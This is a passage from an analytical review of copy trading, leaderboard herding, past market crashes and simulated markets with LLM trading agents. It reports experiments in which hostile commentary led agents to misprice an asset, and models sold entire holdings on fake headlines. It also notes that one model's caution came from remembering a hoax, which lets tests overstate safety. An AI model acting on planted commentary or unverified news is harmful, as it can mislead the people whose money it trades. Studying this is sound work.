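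Pan and colleagues tested whether the crowd knew whom to follow by simulating two portfolios. One copied the users with the highest returns to date, and the other copied the users with the most followers. When each portfolio copied five or ten users, both made money and performed about equally well. With 50 users, only the portfolio based on past returns made a statistically significant profit, and with 100, neither did.

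A large following was therefore a reasonable sign of quality only for the first few of the 300 most followed traders. Among the others, rank had no visible relation to performance. Pan and colleagues compare this with the Music Lab study, where the best songs usually did well and the success of the other songs depended largely on chance.

Pan and colleagues also found that follower counts followed a power law, with a few traders having enormous followings, while high returns became rare much faster, at an exponential rate. They take this as a sign that people followed leaders because others did, even though eToro displayed everyone's performance. The difference in distributions is weak evidence on its own, because followers would also concentrate on a few traders if everyone simply picked from the top of the returns list. The lack of a relation between rank and performance supports their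 explanation better.

### How copied trades swing together

Pan and colleagues calculated the daily share of buy orders among single trades and among copy trades. The variance of this share was 0.006 for single trades and 0.03 for copy trades, so on a typical day it was about 8 percentage points from its average for single trades and 17 points for copy trades. On average, each extra point among single trades went with 1.37 extra points among copy trades.

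Pan and colleagues conclude that looking at others' trades makes people more extreme. In their example, a 60% majority grows to 80%, but with the slope they measured, their model gives only about 64%.

The copies may also have come from only a few original trades. Users made hundreds of copy trades a day, so if these had been independent, the share of buy orders would have varied very little by chance. A variance of 0.03 is what about eight coin flips a day would produce, so copying about eight independent trades many times over could explain the swings, even if nobody's opinion became more extreme. Counting the distinct trades that people copied each day would help separate the two explanations.

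If copiers overreact, the price should later move against them. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.35 between the share of copied trades that were buys and the next day's price trend, but it was significant only at the 0.1 level, not the usual 0.05. They had tried six averaging periods and several time shifts, which makes a chance result more likely. They also defined the trend as the price minus its average over the preceding days, so most of the next day's trend was already settled. The correlation may only reflect copiers buying after the price had fallen.

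A simulated strategy that bet against lopsided copying gives somewhat better evidence, because its results depended on later prices. It made a significant profit when it held each position for one to three days, but Pan and colleagues designed and tested it on the same data.

### Whether popularity stores useful information

Follower counts could be a sensible guide if they summarise what earlier users learned. Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) make this case in *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, using a year of data on 57,455 eToro users. In their model, a user considers a leader with probability proportional to the leader's popularity. The user then checks the leader's recent performance and follows the leader with probability η if it is good and 1−η if it is bad.

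Suppose leader A has 900 followers and a bad recent result, leader B has 100 followers and a good one, and η is 0.6. The weights are 900 × 0.4 = 360 for A and 100 × 0.6 = 60 for B, so 86% of new followers still choose A. This matches Bayes' rule if popularity correctly measures how likely each leader was to be the best before the latest results. Krafft and colleagues prove that when a large group behaves this way, popularity goes on to approximate the right probabilities. The follower counts reflect the earlier evidence, so individual followers don't need to remember it.

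The model fit data on eToro users' follower gains better than five alternatives. As it predicts, good performance attracted more new followers to leaders who were already popular. In a second year of data, however, a rival model based on popularity alone came closer to matching the first model's predictions.

The group's success depends on how its members use popularity. In simulations, even small departures from using popularity in strict proportion made the group's results much worse. The model also assumes that one leader is really better than the others and keeps producing better results. If good results are mostly luck, follower counts mostly reflect who was lucky.

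*When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) suggests that luck was the larger part. The study covered 164,634 eToro traders between April and October 2013, 73% of whom used mirroring. Traders' performance was volatile, and past results did not predict later ones. The correlation between a trader's popularity and 30-day performance averaged only 0.11.

Users still chose by popularity. In a statistical model of who mirrored whom, popularity had a coefficient of 15.68 and performance 0.34. The gap probably exaggerates how much more users cared about popularity, because Joseph and colleagues compared each chosen leader with a trader the user had not chosen, and most traders have few or no followers. Popularity would distinguish chosen leaders from the others well even if users had picked from a list of prominent traders without looking at follower counts.

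People who often changed which traders they mirrored earned more than those who rarely did. Joseph and colleagues suggest that frequent changes help users follow traders during short runs of success. But active users may be more attentive or skilled in other ways, so switching more often might not help everyone.

### Why studies of the same platform disagree about returns

The eToro studies disagree on whether mirroring made money:

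| Study | Period | Average return on mirrored trades | Average return on own trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | August 2010 to January 2012, euro–dollar only | Small gain | Loss |
| Liu and colleagues | June 2010 to October 2012 | Gain of 0.03% | Loss |
| Pelster and Romero Gonzalez | 2012 | Loss | Loss |
| Joseph and colleagues | April to October 2013 | Loss of 0.61% | Loss of 0.07% among people who also mirrored |

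Part of the difference may come from how the studies calculate averages. Joseph and colleagues average each person's trades and then average across people, so someone with ten trades counts as much as someone with ten thousand. Pan and colleagues average over trades, which gives the heaviest users the most weight. It is unclear which type of trade did better in Pelster and Romero Gonzalez's study, because they report higher returns for mirror trades in one passage and for single trades in another. They conclude that social trading did not significantly improve performance.

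The pattern of wins and losses suggests another reason. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* (Liu, Nacher and colleagues, 2018) examined 28.5 million trades by 81,300 people. Mirror trades made money about 83% of the time, far more often than single trades. But a winning mirror trade gained only about 0.18%, while a losing one lost about 0.9%. At those sizes, a follower must win about 83.6% of the time to break even. The average return was therefore close to zero, and a few more large losses in another year would make it negative. Copying single trades by hand did worse than trading alone.

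A trader can produce such a record by selling winners quickly and holding losers in the hope that they recover, a habit called the disposition effect. The performance measure on eToro rewarded this habit because it counted only closed trades. A leader with a large loss on an open position could still appear to have an excellent month.

Having followers may make the habit worse. Pelster and Romero Gonzalez found that traders were less likely to close trades with many followers and more likely to add to them, especially when the trades were losing money. Leaders may be reluctant to admit a mistake in public, or users may prefer leaders who already trade this way. Pelster and Romero Gonzalez also found some evidence that followers were drawn to people with a strong disposition effect.

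### Copying and risk in the laboratory

Platform data can't easily show whether copying makes people take more risk, because people who already take more risk may be more likely to join. Apesteguia and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 176 students in Heidelberg. Each student chose one of four assets, ranging from safe to very risky. In each of 40 periods, the riskiest asset had a 4% chance of crashing to half its starting price, so a student who never sold it had about an 80% chance of a crash.

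The students then chose again under one of three conditions. The 80 in the baseline group got no new information. Another 48 saw a list of the baseline group's first-round choices and profits, with the highest earners at the top. The last 48 saw the same list with a copy button next to each person. Pressing it gave them whatever that person earned in the second round.

In the baseline group, 32.5% of students chose the riskiest asset, compared with 48% of those who saw the list. In the group with the button, 65% either chose it or copied someone who had chosen it in the first round. Only one of the 48 students in that group had made choices consistent with such a risky asset in an earlier test of risk appetite.

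The list clearly increased risk-taking. The button's additional effect is less certain because the groups were small. A standard comparison of 48% with 65% gives a p-value of about 0.10.

Ranking by profit explains much of the result. When 80 people choose between safe and risky assets, the top earner will usually be someone who took a large risk and was lucky. Of the 17 students who used the button, 12 copied the top earner. More cautious students were more likely to copy, so those who used the button tended to be the least suited to the risk.

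The top earner then unexpectedly switched to a much less risky asset and did well with it. The group with the button had the highest average earnings, although most of its copiers had picked a leader with a risky record. They had relied on the leader's past choices, which were a poor guide to the next one.

### Leaderboards on cryptocurrency platforms

Copy trading has since spread to cryptocurrency exchanges, where leaderboard order strongly affects who gains followers. *Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2024) uses data collected from two platforms, TraderWagon and Bybit, between October 2022 and August 2023. By default, TraderWagon's leaderboard ranked portfolios by their recent percentage return, and Bybit's ranked them by their copiers' total profit over seven days. On each platform, popularity followed the default ranking more closely than any other measure.

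Some of the link on Bybit is automatic, because a portfolio with more copiers can earn a larger total profit for them. TraderWagon's ranking doesn't have this problem. An extra 100 percentage points of return on TraderWagon filled at most about 5% more of a portfolio's copier slots, while appearing on the first page of the leaderboard filled 22% more at the median. After TraderWagon moved the leaderboard off its front page in March 2023, the first-page effect fell to 13%.

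The British consumer group Which? saw something similar when it watched ten beginners choose whom to copy in February 2026. Most felt overwhelmed by the choice and tended towards the most popular options, and one of the apps listed these first.

Leaders can exploit these rankings. TraderWagon let each person run six portfolios, close the losing ones at any time and open new ones. The median portfolio lasted 2.9 days. If a leader makes random bets that win half the time in each of six portfolios, there is a 55% chance that at least one portfolio wins its first three bets. That portfolio may reach the leaderboard, while the failures disappear from view. The leader receives 10% of the copiers' profits and bears none of their losses.

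Bybit's "Gold" badge for sustained success did not solve the problem. Bybit allowed Gold leaders up to 2,000 copiers, compared with 100 for beginners. People who copied them typically made money for about a week after the promotion, and then the copiers' results fell sharply. Some decline is likely whenever a platform promotes traders after an unusually good run, but this one came just as more people could copy them.

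Watching a leader's behaviour for signs of trouble may not help much either. In *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, Peng (2026) followed 10,395 accounts on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid for 11 months. Excluding market-wide crashes, 2,621 accounts, about a quarter, fell more than 70% below their peak through trading losses and did not recover promptly. In 69% of the cases Peng could analyse, the trader had shown no earlier change in behaviour, such as heavier borrowing or fewer automatic stop orders. Such a change came before the losses in only 9%.

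Peng also built a warning system, but when tested on accounts set aside in advance, it did no better than chance at telling traders who were about to fail from stable ones. Peng judged these accounts large enough to be worth copying, but many may have had no followers.

### The price of arriving second

A follower can pick a skilled trader and still lose money by paying a higher price than the trader did. Some new tokens trade on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase, so a copier always pays more than the trader being copied. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026), which uses AI agents to choose whom to copy, calls this the "imitation penalty". This penalty limits how much a crowd can profit from copying one trader, because each copier raises the price for the next.

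On exchanges with ordinary buyers and sellers, a copier will probably pay more than the original trader, but may not, since new sellers can arrive before the copy goes through. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, tested this on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. About 69% of its 1.54 million accounts had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89% of the gains. Jia and Sun's program copied successful accounts with real bets of about $1 each. It paid more than the original trader in 13 of 20 purchases, the same in five and less in two. The median copy went through 112 seconds late.

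The program lost $3.04 on about $20 of bets, too small a sample to show whether the strategy works. A larger simulation with 283 purchases gained about $44, but it would have lost money without one lucky trade that made $56. However, accounts that made a profit one week had 2.6 times the odds of making one the next week. Much of this pattern disappeared when Jia and Sun left out accounts with no gain or loss in the first week, so it was partly due to the difference between active and idle accounts.

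Jia and Sun also built a team of AI agents that investigates why a successful account made a particular trade. One agent studies the account's history, another studies the relevant news, and a third challenges their explanations. All of them run on the same Qwen model, so the third may overlook the same things as the agents it checks. The program doesn't use the team's reports to decide what to copy.

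### AI agents trading with real money

Nobody seems to have published a study of people copying an AI trader because of its record. The closest evidence comes from people who fund their own AI agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 such agents that traded 12 meme coins (joke-themed cryptocurrencies) for 21 days in February and March 2026. All of them ran on the same Qwen model. Of the 3,454 active agents, 1,544 bought the same coin within one hour on March 1.

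Barton and colleagues call this behaviour "strongly social", but agents with the same model and similar market data could all buy at once without copying anyone. They also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. These are not necessarily information cascades, and ten sales may have been ordinary, since the agents together made roughly 100 trades in an average ten-minute period. The overlap between two agents' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the organisers regularly removed the weakest coin, which left fewer coins to choose from and would raise the overlap even without herding.

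A second group of agents provides better evidence about rankings. These agents traded about 100 cryptocurrency contracts and other products between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Each agent's prompt listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded products. The agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in these nine products, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had picked at random.

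Large price moves could attract agents even without a list, so Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which appeared on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which had moved by a similar amount but didn't appear. Agents chose the third-biggest about 1.75 times as often as they would have without the list. The list ranked products rather than traders, but the effect resembles the one that Kawai and colleagues found among people.

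### What the records cannot show

People decide for themselves whether to copy, so comparing copiers with others doesn't isolate the effect of copying. In the study by Joseph and colleagues, people who never mirrored gained 0.01% per trade on average, while those who did lost 0.11%. Some traders may have started mirroring because they were already losing. Comparing each person's mirrored trades with their own reduces this problem, and the mirrored trades still did worse. But people may mirror when markets are unusually hard to read, or for riskier investments.

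Followers looking through the current list of leaders also see mostly survivors, because leaders who fail close their portfolios or leave. Peng guarded against this by fixing the set of accounts at the start and keeping those that later collapsed. Even this is difficult to do well, because 65% of the apparent collapses were people withdrawing their money.

The early studies are also not fully independent. Pan, Krafft, Liu, Pelster, Joseph and their co-authors all used trades from the same broker between 2010 and 2013, and several used overlapping data. Their agreement is weak evidence about other platforms or later years.

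These records also can't show that copying moves prices in a large market. The trades that Pan and colleagues studied totaled about $47 million over 17 months, while currency markets trade trillions of dollars a day. Copiers could have bought at bad times, but they couldn't have moved the euro. For larger volumes, there is only theory. In *Social trading, correlated retail investing and non-fundamental speculation*, Russ adds correlated orders from small investors to a standard market model and finds that the small investors lose while professionals gain. A crowd of copiers in a thinly traded coin fits that model better than the early eToro users did.

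### Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Automatic mirroring works the same way whether the follower is a person or an AI agent. Once followers have chosen a leader, the platform copies the leader's mistakes into every follower's account. The followers' own ability to judge an investment matters only if they intervene. If a thousand agents with different models all mirror one trader, their trades reflect only one independent judgement.

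Rankings probably influence AI agents as well as human traders. The agents studied by Barton and colleagues favoured the products on display, and the agents in the song experiment herded more when the most recommended titles came first. A developer who gives an agent a list of top traders is therefore partly choosing whom it will follow.

Some human weaknesses may matter less for agents. The eToro users whom Joseph and colleagues studied followed only two or three people at a time, while an agent could compare thousands of records, include open losses and adjust for risk. It also need not be embarrassed to close a losing trade. But better analysis can't find lasting skill where there is none, and agents that apply the same analysis to the same public records will tend to choose the same leaders. In simulations, Joseph and colleagues found that traders earned more when they gave more weight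 to performance and less to popularity. Doing the same might help each agent, but it would also make popularity match performance more closely and could concentrate followers on the traders with the best recent results.

False reputations may become easier to produce. A person can manage six portfolios by hand, but a program could run 1,024 accounts that bet at random. On average, one would win ten times in a row. An agent that saw only that account's record could not tell whether it came from luck or skill.

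## Past market crashes: common rules, common positions and false news

A thousand accounts that copy the same bad trader will lose money together. They cause a crash only if their sales push the price down and the lower price makes others sell too.

### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose each 1% fall in a price triggers sales that push it down a further k%. An initial fall of s leads to a second fall of ks, a third of k²s, and so on. If k is below 1, the falls add up to s/(1−k). This is how a 2% shock grows:

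| Rounds of falls | Total fall if k = 0.5 | Total fall if k = 0.8 | Total fall if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the shock itself) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 4% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 8.9% | 20% |
| Final fall | 4% | 10% | no stable end |

When k is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before. The price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading.

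The value of k is the amount traders sell after a 1% fall multiplied by the price impact of each dollar sold. Suppose traders sell $1 billion of shares after each 1% fall, and it takes $2 billion of sales to push the price down 1%. Then k is 0.5. If half the buyers leave, $1 billion of sales is enough to push the price down 1%, and k rises to 1 even though no seller has changed plans.

The speed of selling matters because buyers take time to arrive. If the $1 billion of sales is spread over a week, many investors can notice the lower price and buy. If it all arrives within a minute, only the buyers already in the market can absorb it. Kohli models this in the simulated market for AI wealth managers. The effect of past sales on the price fades as buyers return, so selling over several days reduces the largest fall.

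In reality k changes during a crash. In Kohli's model, four times as much unabsorbed selling moves the price only twice as far, so k falls as sales increase. But price impact also grows with recent volatility, and a sell-off raises volatility, so k can rise when the market is already falling.

### October 1987: a common selling rule

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%. Bernhardt and Eckblad, in *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, call it the largest one-day stock market decline in history. Over four trading days the index lost 31%, and American shares lost about $1 trillion in value.

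Many large investors were using a strategy called portfolio insurance. They wanted the protection of a put option (the right to sell at a set price) without paying for one. They imitated a put by selling shares or index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as the market fell, and buying them back as it rose.

A simplified rule shows how much selling this can produce. An investor with $100 never wants to have less than $80, so she keeps three times the $20 gap, or $60, in shares. If shares fall 1%, hers are worth $59.40 and the gap shrinks to $19.40. She should now hold only $58.20 in shares, so she sells $1.20 worth, or 2% of her holding. Under this rule, she sells whether or not shares have become cheap.

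This works well for one investor, because her sales are too small to move the price. But in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the official inquiry's staff recalls that investors had this kind of protection on $60–90 billion of shares. If they had all followed the simplified rule, they would have had to sell $1.2–1.8 billion of shares for each 1% fall.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that bad news started the decline. A large trade deficit pushed up interest rates, and a tax proposal hurt the shares of takeover targets. Portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds facing customer withdrawals then sold mechanically. Other traders expected these sales to continue and sold ahead of them, which pushed prices lower and triggered more mechanical selling.

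There were surprisingly few sellers. On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion through futures. Only 3% of all publicly traded shares changed hands during the four-day decline. A small amount of trading can wipe out a lot of paper value because every share is valued at the latest price, including those nobody is selling.

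The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer assumed it could sell when its formula required, because the market could absorb ordinary sales, but the formulas required them all to sell at once. Normally, arbitrage traders buy futures or shares, whichever is cheaper, and sell the other, which keeps the two prices in line. After midday the stock exchange's automated order system was no longer useful for this, and both markets came close to free fall.

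It is uncertain how much of the fall came from feedback. Index futures were still well below their August peak at the end of October, so part of the decline may have been a lasting correction of high prices. If news alone had justified a 20% fall over the four days, a k of about 0.35 would explain the full 31%. If news had justified only a 10% fall, k would have to be about 0.68.

Similar rules are still common. Kohli cites estimates that investors manage up to $2 trillion with strategies that respond to volatility, typically by selling when prices start to swing more widely.

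### August 2007: common positions

The quantitative hedge funds that lost heavily in August 2007 had ended up with similar holdings, even though they didn't all use the same formula. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on them.

The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type as theirs. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. It lost 6.85% from August 7 to 9, then gained 5.92% on August 10. Its loss for the whole week was 0.43%, so someone who looked only at weekly results would have missed the episode.

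The rapid rebound suggests that forced sales, not bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. Khandani and Lo propose that a large fund sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps because lenders wanted more collateral after it had lost money on mortgages. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which added to the losses of the rest. If this explanation is right, the funds whose holdings overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most.

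Borrowing made the feedback stronger. Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares, bought with $25 of its own money and $75 of borrowed money. A 1% fall in the share price leaves it with $24 of its own, and to keep the same ratio of shares to its own money, it must sell $3 of shares. If it had started with $12.50 of its own, it would have to sell $7. Khandani and Lo found that their test strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and they think funds borrowed more to make up for such declines.

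With borrowing at the high end of the range they consider, the three-day loss of 6.85% becomes about 27%. Press reports at the time put the losses of well-known funds at 5% to 30% so far that month. A fund that halved its positions before August 10 would have gained only half of the rebound.

A lack of buyers probably made things worse. Khandani and Lo's 2008 follow-up, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of individual trades to simulate a strategy that bought falling shares and sold rising ones every few minutes. This is roughly what a market maker does, a trader who stands ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. The strategy made money before and after the week of August 6 but lost money during it. Khandani and Lo infer that some of the hedge funds acting as market makers began to withdraw on August 8. Unlike official market makers, these funds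 had no duty to keep trading.

All this evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative. They had no access to the funds' trades, so they couldn't identify the first seller or confirm that there was one. But the losses fit their account well. On August 7 and 8 the overall stock market hardly moved, and the losses were almost entirely at quantitative funds.

Each of these funds typically held several hundred positions, which protects against bad news about any one company but not against a forced sale by another fund with the same positions. AI agents with overlapping portfolios would face the same risk.

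### May 6, 2010: a common limit on risk

The 2010 flash crash was much faster. The Dow lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). No economic news could explain the movement.

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and wrote a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

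Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. When traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even though no new buyers have appeared. Suppose this raises trading from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute. The program, set to sell 9% of volume, would then sell 2,700 contracts a minute instead of 900, just as buyers are becoming scarce.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45 p.m., waiting buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. After the exchange paused trading for five seconds, the price stopped falling and soon began to recover.

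The selling pressure had already spread to individual shares, partly because some traders had been buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many small investors also had stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

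As prices fell on May 6, the relationship between high-frequency traders' trading and price movements did not change significantly. These traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were an obvious possible cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade, with the accounts behind it, to examine the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts, which had made about a third of all trading volume on the previous three days.

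These traders therefore don't seem to have started the crash, but they couldn't stop it. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on that day or the three before it. Including slower market makers raises that maximum to about 6,000, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. Each firm was sensibly limiting its own risk, but because they all kept their limits small, the market as a whole had little capacity to absorb a large sale.

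The fast traders may have deepened the last part of the fall. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices dropped significantly further. That is a small number for an ordinary day, but nearly twice what buyers were still offering to take when the pause began.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, disputed the importance of the large order, pointing out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. These figures don't settle the matter, because the 9% mostly reflects the program's own target and total volume includes contracts that changed hands many times. The order looks very large compared with the 6,000 contracts that the intermediaries were willing to hold. CME Group also had an interest in showing that its market had worked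 properly.

### False news: a common source

In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, a figure Wang and Saxena cite. The release claimed, among other things, that the chief executive had resigned. News services repeated the claim, so an investor who checked a second outlet could have mistaken the same release for independent confirmation.

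On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell about 1% within minutes and recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House denied the story.

In the formula, false news mainly affects s, the initial fall. If everyone who holds a share reads the same alarming report, the first wave of selling can be very large even when k is zero. Automatic selling rules can then add to the fall. When Wang and Saxena showed the fake Emulex release to three current AI models, all three sold their whole position.

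Both hoaxes collapsed once someone with authority denied them, so prices could recover quickly, but investors who had sold at the bottom still lost money. A false report that is harder to disprove, such as a rumour about a bank's hidden losses, could keep a price down for much longer.

### Whether anyone was copying

None of these events required an information cascade. Portfolio insurers sold because they were following a formula. The funds of 2007 sold to limit their own losses, and the rebound suggests that they would have done better to keep their positions. The program that sold futures in 2010 didn't take prices into account. Readers of the Emulex release believed it.

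According to the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), the "Cascade Theory" is perhaps the most widely held view of the 1987 crash. Here, "cascade" means that falling futures and share prices pull each other down, not that investors disregard their private signals.

Some investors probably did copy others. In 1987, those who knew nothing about portfolio insurance could have taken the heavy selling as a sign that others had bad news. The traders who sold ahead of the insurers were also responding to other people's choices, but they sold because they expected the insurers' formula-driven sales to lower the price. They could have done so even if they thought shares were already cheap.

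Hiding AI agents' trades from one another would therefore not prevent crashes like these, because agents with the same stop-loss level react to the price.

### Attributing a market fall to AI agents

Officials are largely concerned about what AI trading agents might do. Wang and Saxena report that in mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the SEC 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by AI agents at brokers. Neither is evidence that agents have already caused a crash. Kohli cites events in 1987, 2007 and 2010 as precedents, all long before agents built on language models began to trade.

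The amounts of money that AI agents trade are still small where figures exist. In October 2026, the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts equaled about 6% of the value of the single order that regulators blamed for the 2010 crash.

If AI agents sold during a crash, the timing alone would be weak evidence that they caused it, because they may have been reacting to the fall like everyone else. Investigators would need to estimate how far the price would have fallen without them, and the feedback formula shows why the answer can be surprising.

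Suppose a 2% shock grows to a 10% fall because k is 0.8, and AI agents account for 0.1 of that. Without them, k would be 0.7 and the fall would be 6.7%. The agents made only an eighth of the follow-on sales, but removing them would have made the crash a third smaller. The same is true of any other group that made an eighth of those sales, so if each group were blamed for the share of the crash that its removal would have prevented, the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

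Investigators would also need better records than exchanges usually keep. Even with full account data, Kirilenko and colleagues had to sort traders by how often they traded and how much they held. By those measures, an AI agent that trades twice a day looks like any other small investor. Barton and colleagues could spot agents rushing to buy the same meme coin only because their study covered a platform's own agents.

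A broker with separate accounts for agents could identify their orders. Logs of what each agent read before it sold would help to determine whether the agents were reacting to the same headline or following the same selling rule.

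## Simulated markets with AI traders: when agreement helps and when it causes a crash

In a simulated market, researchers can rerun a crash without one group of traders, which is impossible with a real crash. They also set the asset's true value, so they can measure exactly how far traders push the price away from it.

### Agents that know roughly what the asset is worth

Ross and colleagues, who measured how closely different models' trading decisions match, also had models trade in a market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. In each round, the AI agents saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an estimate of the asset's true value, then decided how much to buy or sell. The other traders were noise traders, who place random orders. All the AI agents in a market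 used the same model, and Ross and colleagues ran each version of the market five times.

Prices followed the true value more closely as AI agents replaced noise traders, whichever model the agents used. In markets with only AI agents, the average gap between price and true value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini scores lowest of the three on general ability tests. It seems to have done best here because it traded most aggressively, ordering about 1.5 shares for each dollar of mispricing, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet.

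Agreement helps in this market because the agents' orders shrink as the price approaches the true value. Suppose each agent orders λ shares for every dollar of mispricing, and the price moves by δ times the average order. The agents then close a fraction λδ of the gap in each round. If λ is 1.5 and δ is 0.2 (an invented figure), they close 30% of it, so a $20 gap shrinks to $14, then $9.80, and is less than $1 after nine rounds. In a thinner market, δ is larger and the same orders can push the price past the true value. If λδ is above 2, the price swings from one side of the true value to the other, and the gap grows each round.

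This is a weak test of the models' judgement, because the agents had the approximate answer in their prompts and the noise traders had no information. A one-line program that bought below the displayed value and sold above it would also have improved prices.

### When the commentary is wrong

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments on the market each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, AI agents still made prices more accurate. In the hostile version, all eight comments said the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The pricing error then grew with the share of AI agents. In markets with only AI agents, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders.

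With the generic comments, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the hostile comments, only 68% of orders did in the Gemini market, 54% in the Haiku market and 42% in the Sonnet market. Figures near 50% would be expected if the agents had settled on the wrong value. If they hold the price steady at too low a level, about half their orders are purchases, which push it towards the true value, and half are sales, which push it away. In this experiment, a lasting wrong price was more of a danger than a sudden crash.

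The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so an agent may have believed the commentary or just followed the instruction. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, went wrong most often, which could mean it trusted the commentators more or followed instructions more faithfully. Repeating the experiment with the same claims but no instruction would help separate deference from obedience.

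Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and eight unanimous comments in every round are more extreme than most news. They expect agents on different models to make the same errors, because all the agents read the same comments. But each market used only one model, so they didn't test this.

### When agents share only some of their documents

Real agents usually share only part of what they read. In the 2026 workshop paper *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song had agents look up documents before trading cryptocurrencies and varied the fraction of documents they had in common. The agents all saw the same market data, followed the same cautious risk limits and could not communicate.

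As the shared fraction rose from none to all, the average correlation between two agents' trading actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 25 independent agents at a correlation of 0.04, and at most about 2.4 at 0.41. Some of the extra agreement may have come from agents correctly reading the same documents, so the loss of useful independence could be smaller than this.

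The agents' combined position also became more volatile, while their average profit did not systematically improve. Song's agents became less independent without any clear gain, unlike those in the earlier rating service example, which each became more accurate by switching to the common source.

Song used backtests, which replay past prices, so the agents' orders could not move the market. The study therefore shows how shared reading synchronises orders, but it can't show whether those orders would cause a crash.

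### How three models respond to a headline

Wang and Saxena based their simulated traders on tests of three real models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each model made 324 decisions, three for each of 108 market snapshots. A snapshot showed a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, which the model either had just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Half the snapshots also included an unsourced headline reporting that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. The model chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

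DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Almost every sale covered the entire holding, although the models could have reduced their positions slightly while they waited for more news. The exact story made little difference. When Wang and Saxena replaced the investigation with a cut in the company's forecasts or the resignation of its chief executive, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

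All three models sold on the fake Emulex press release, but they reacted differently to other hoaxes. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases after the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 and after a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on these two hoaxes and almost always wrote that the news needed confirmation. After a tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, Gemini sold 97% of the time, DeepSeek 25% and Luna never.

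When the Associated Press tweet included Barack Obama's name, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time. Most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold 96% of the time. The lower rate apparently came from memory of the incident rather than better judgment of such claims, so tests that use famous hoaxes can make a model look safer than it is.

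The models could not look for a second source in these tests. A real agent with a search tool might check the story first, especially if it runs on a model as cautious as Luna.

### How a few hundred sales cause a crash

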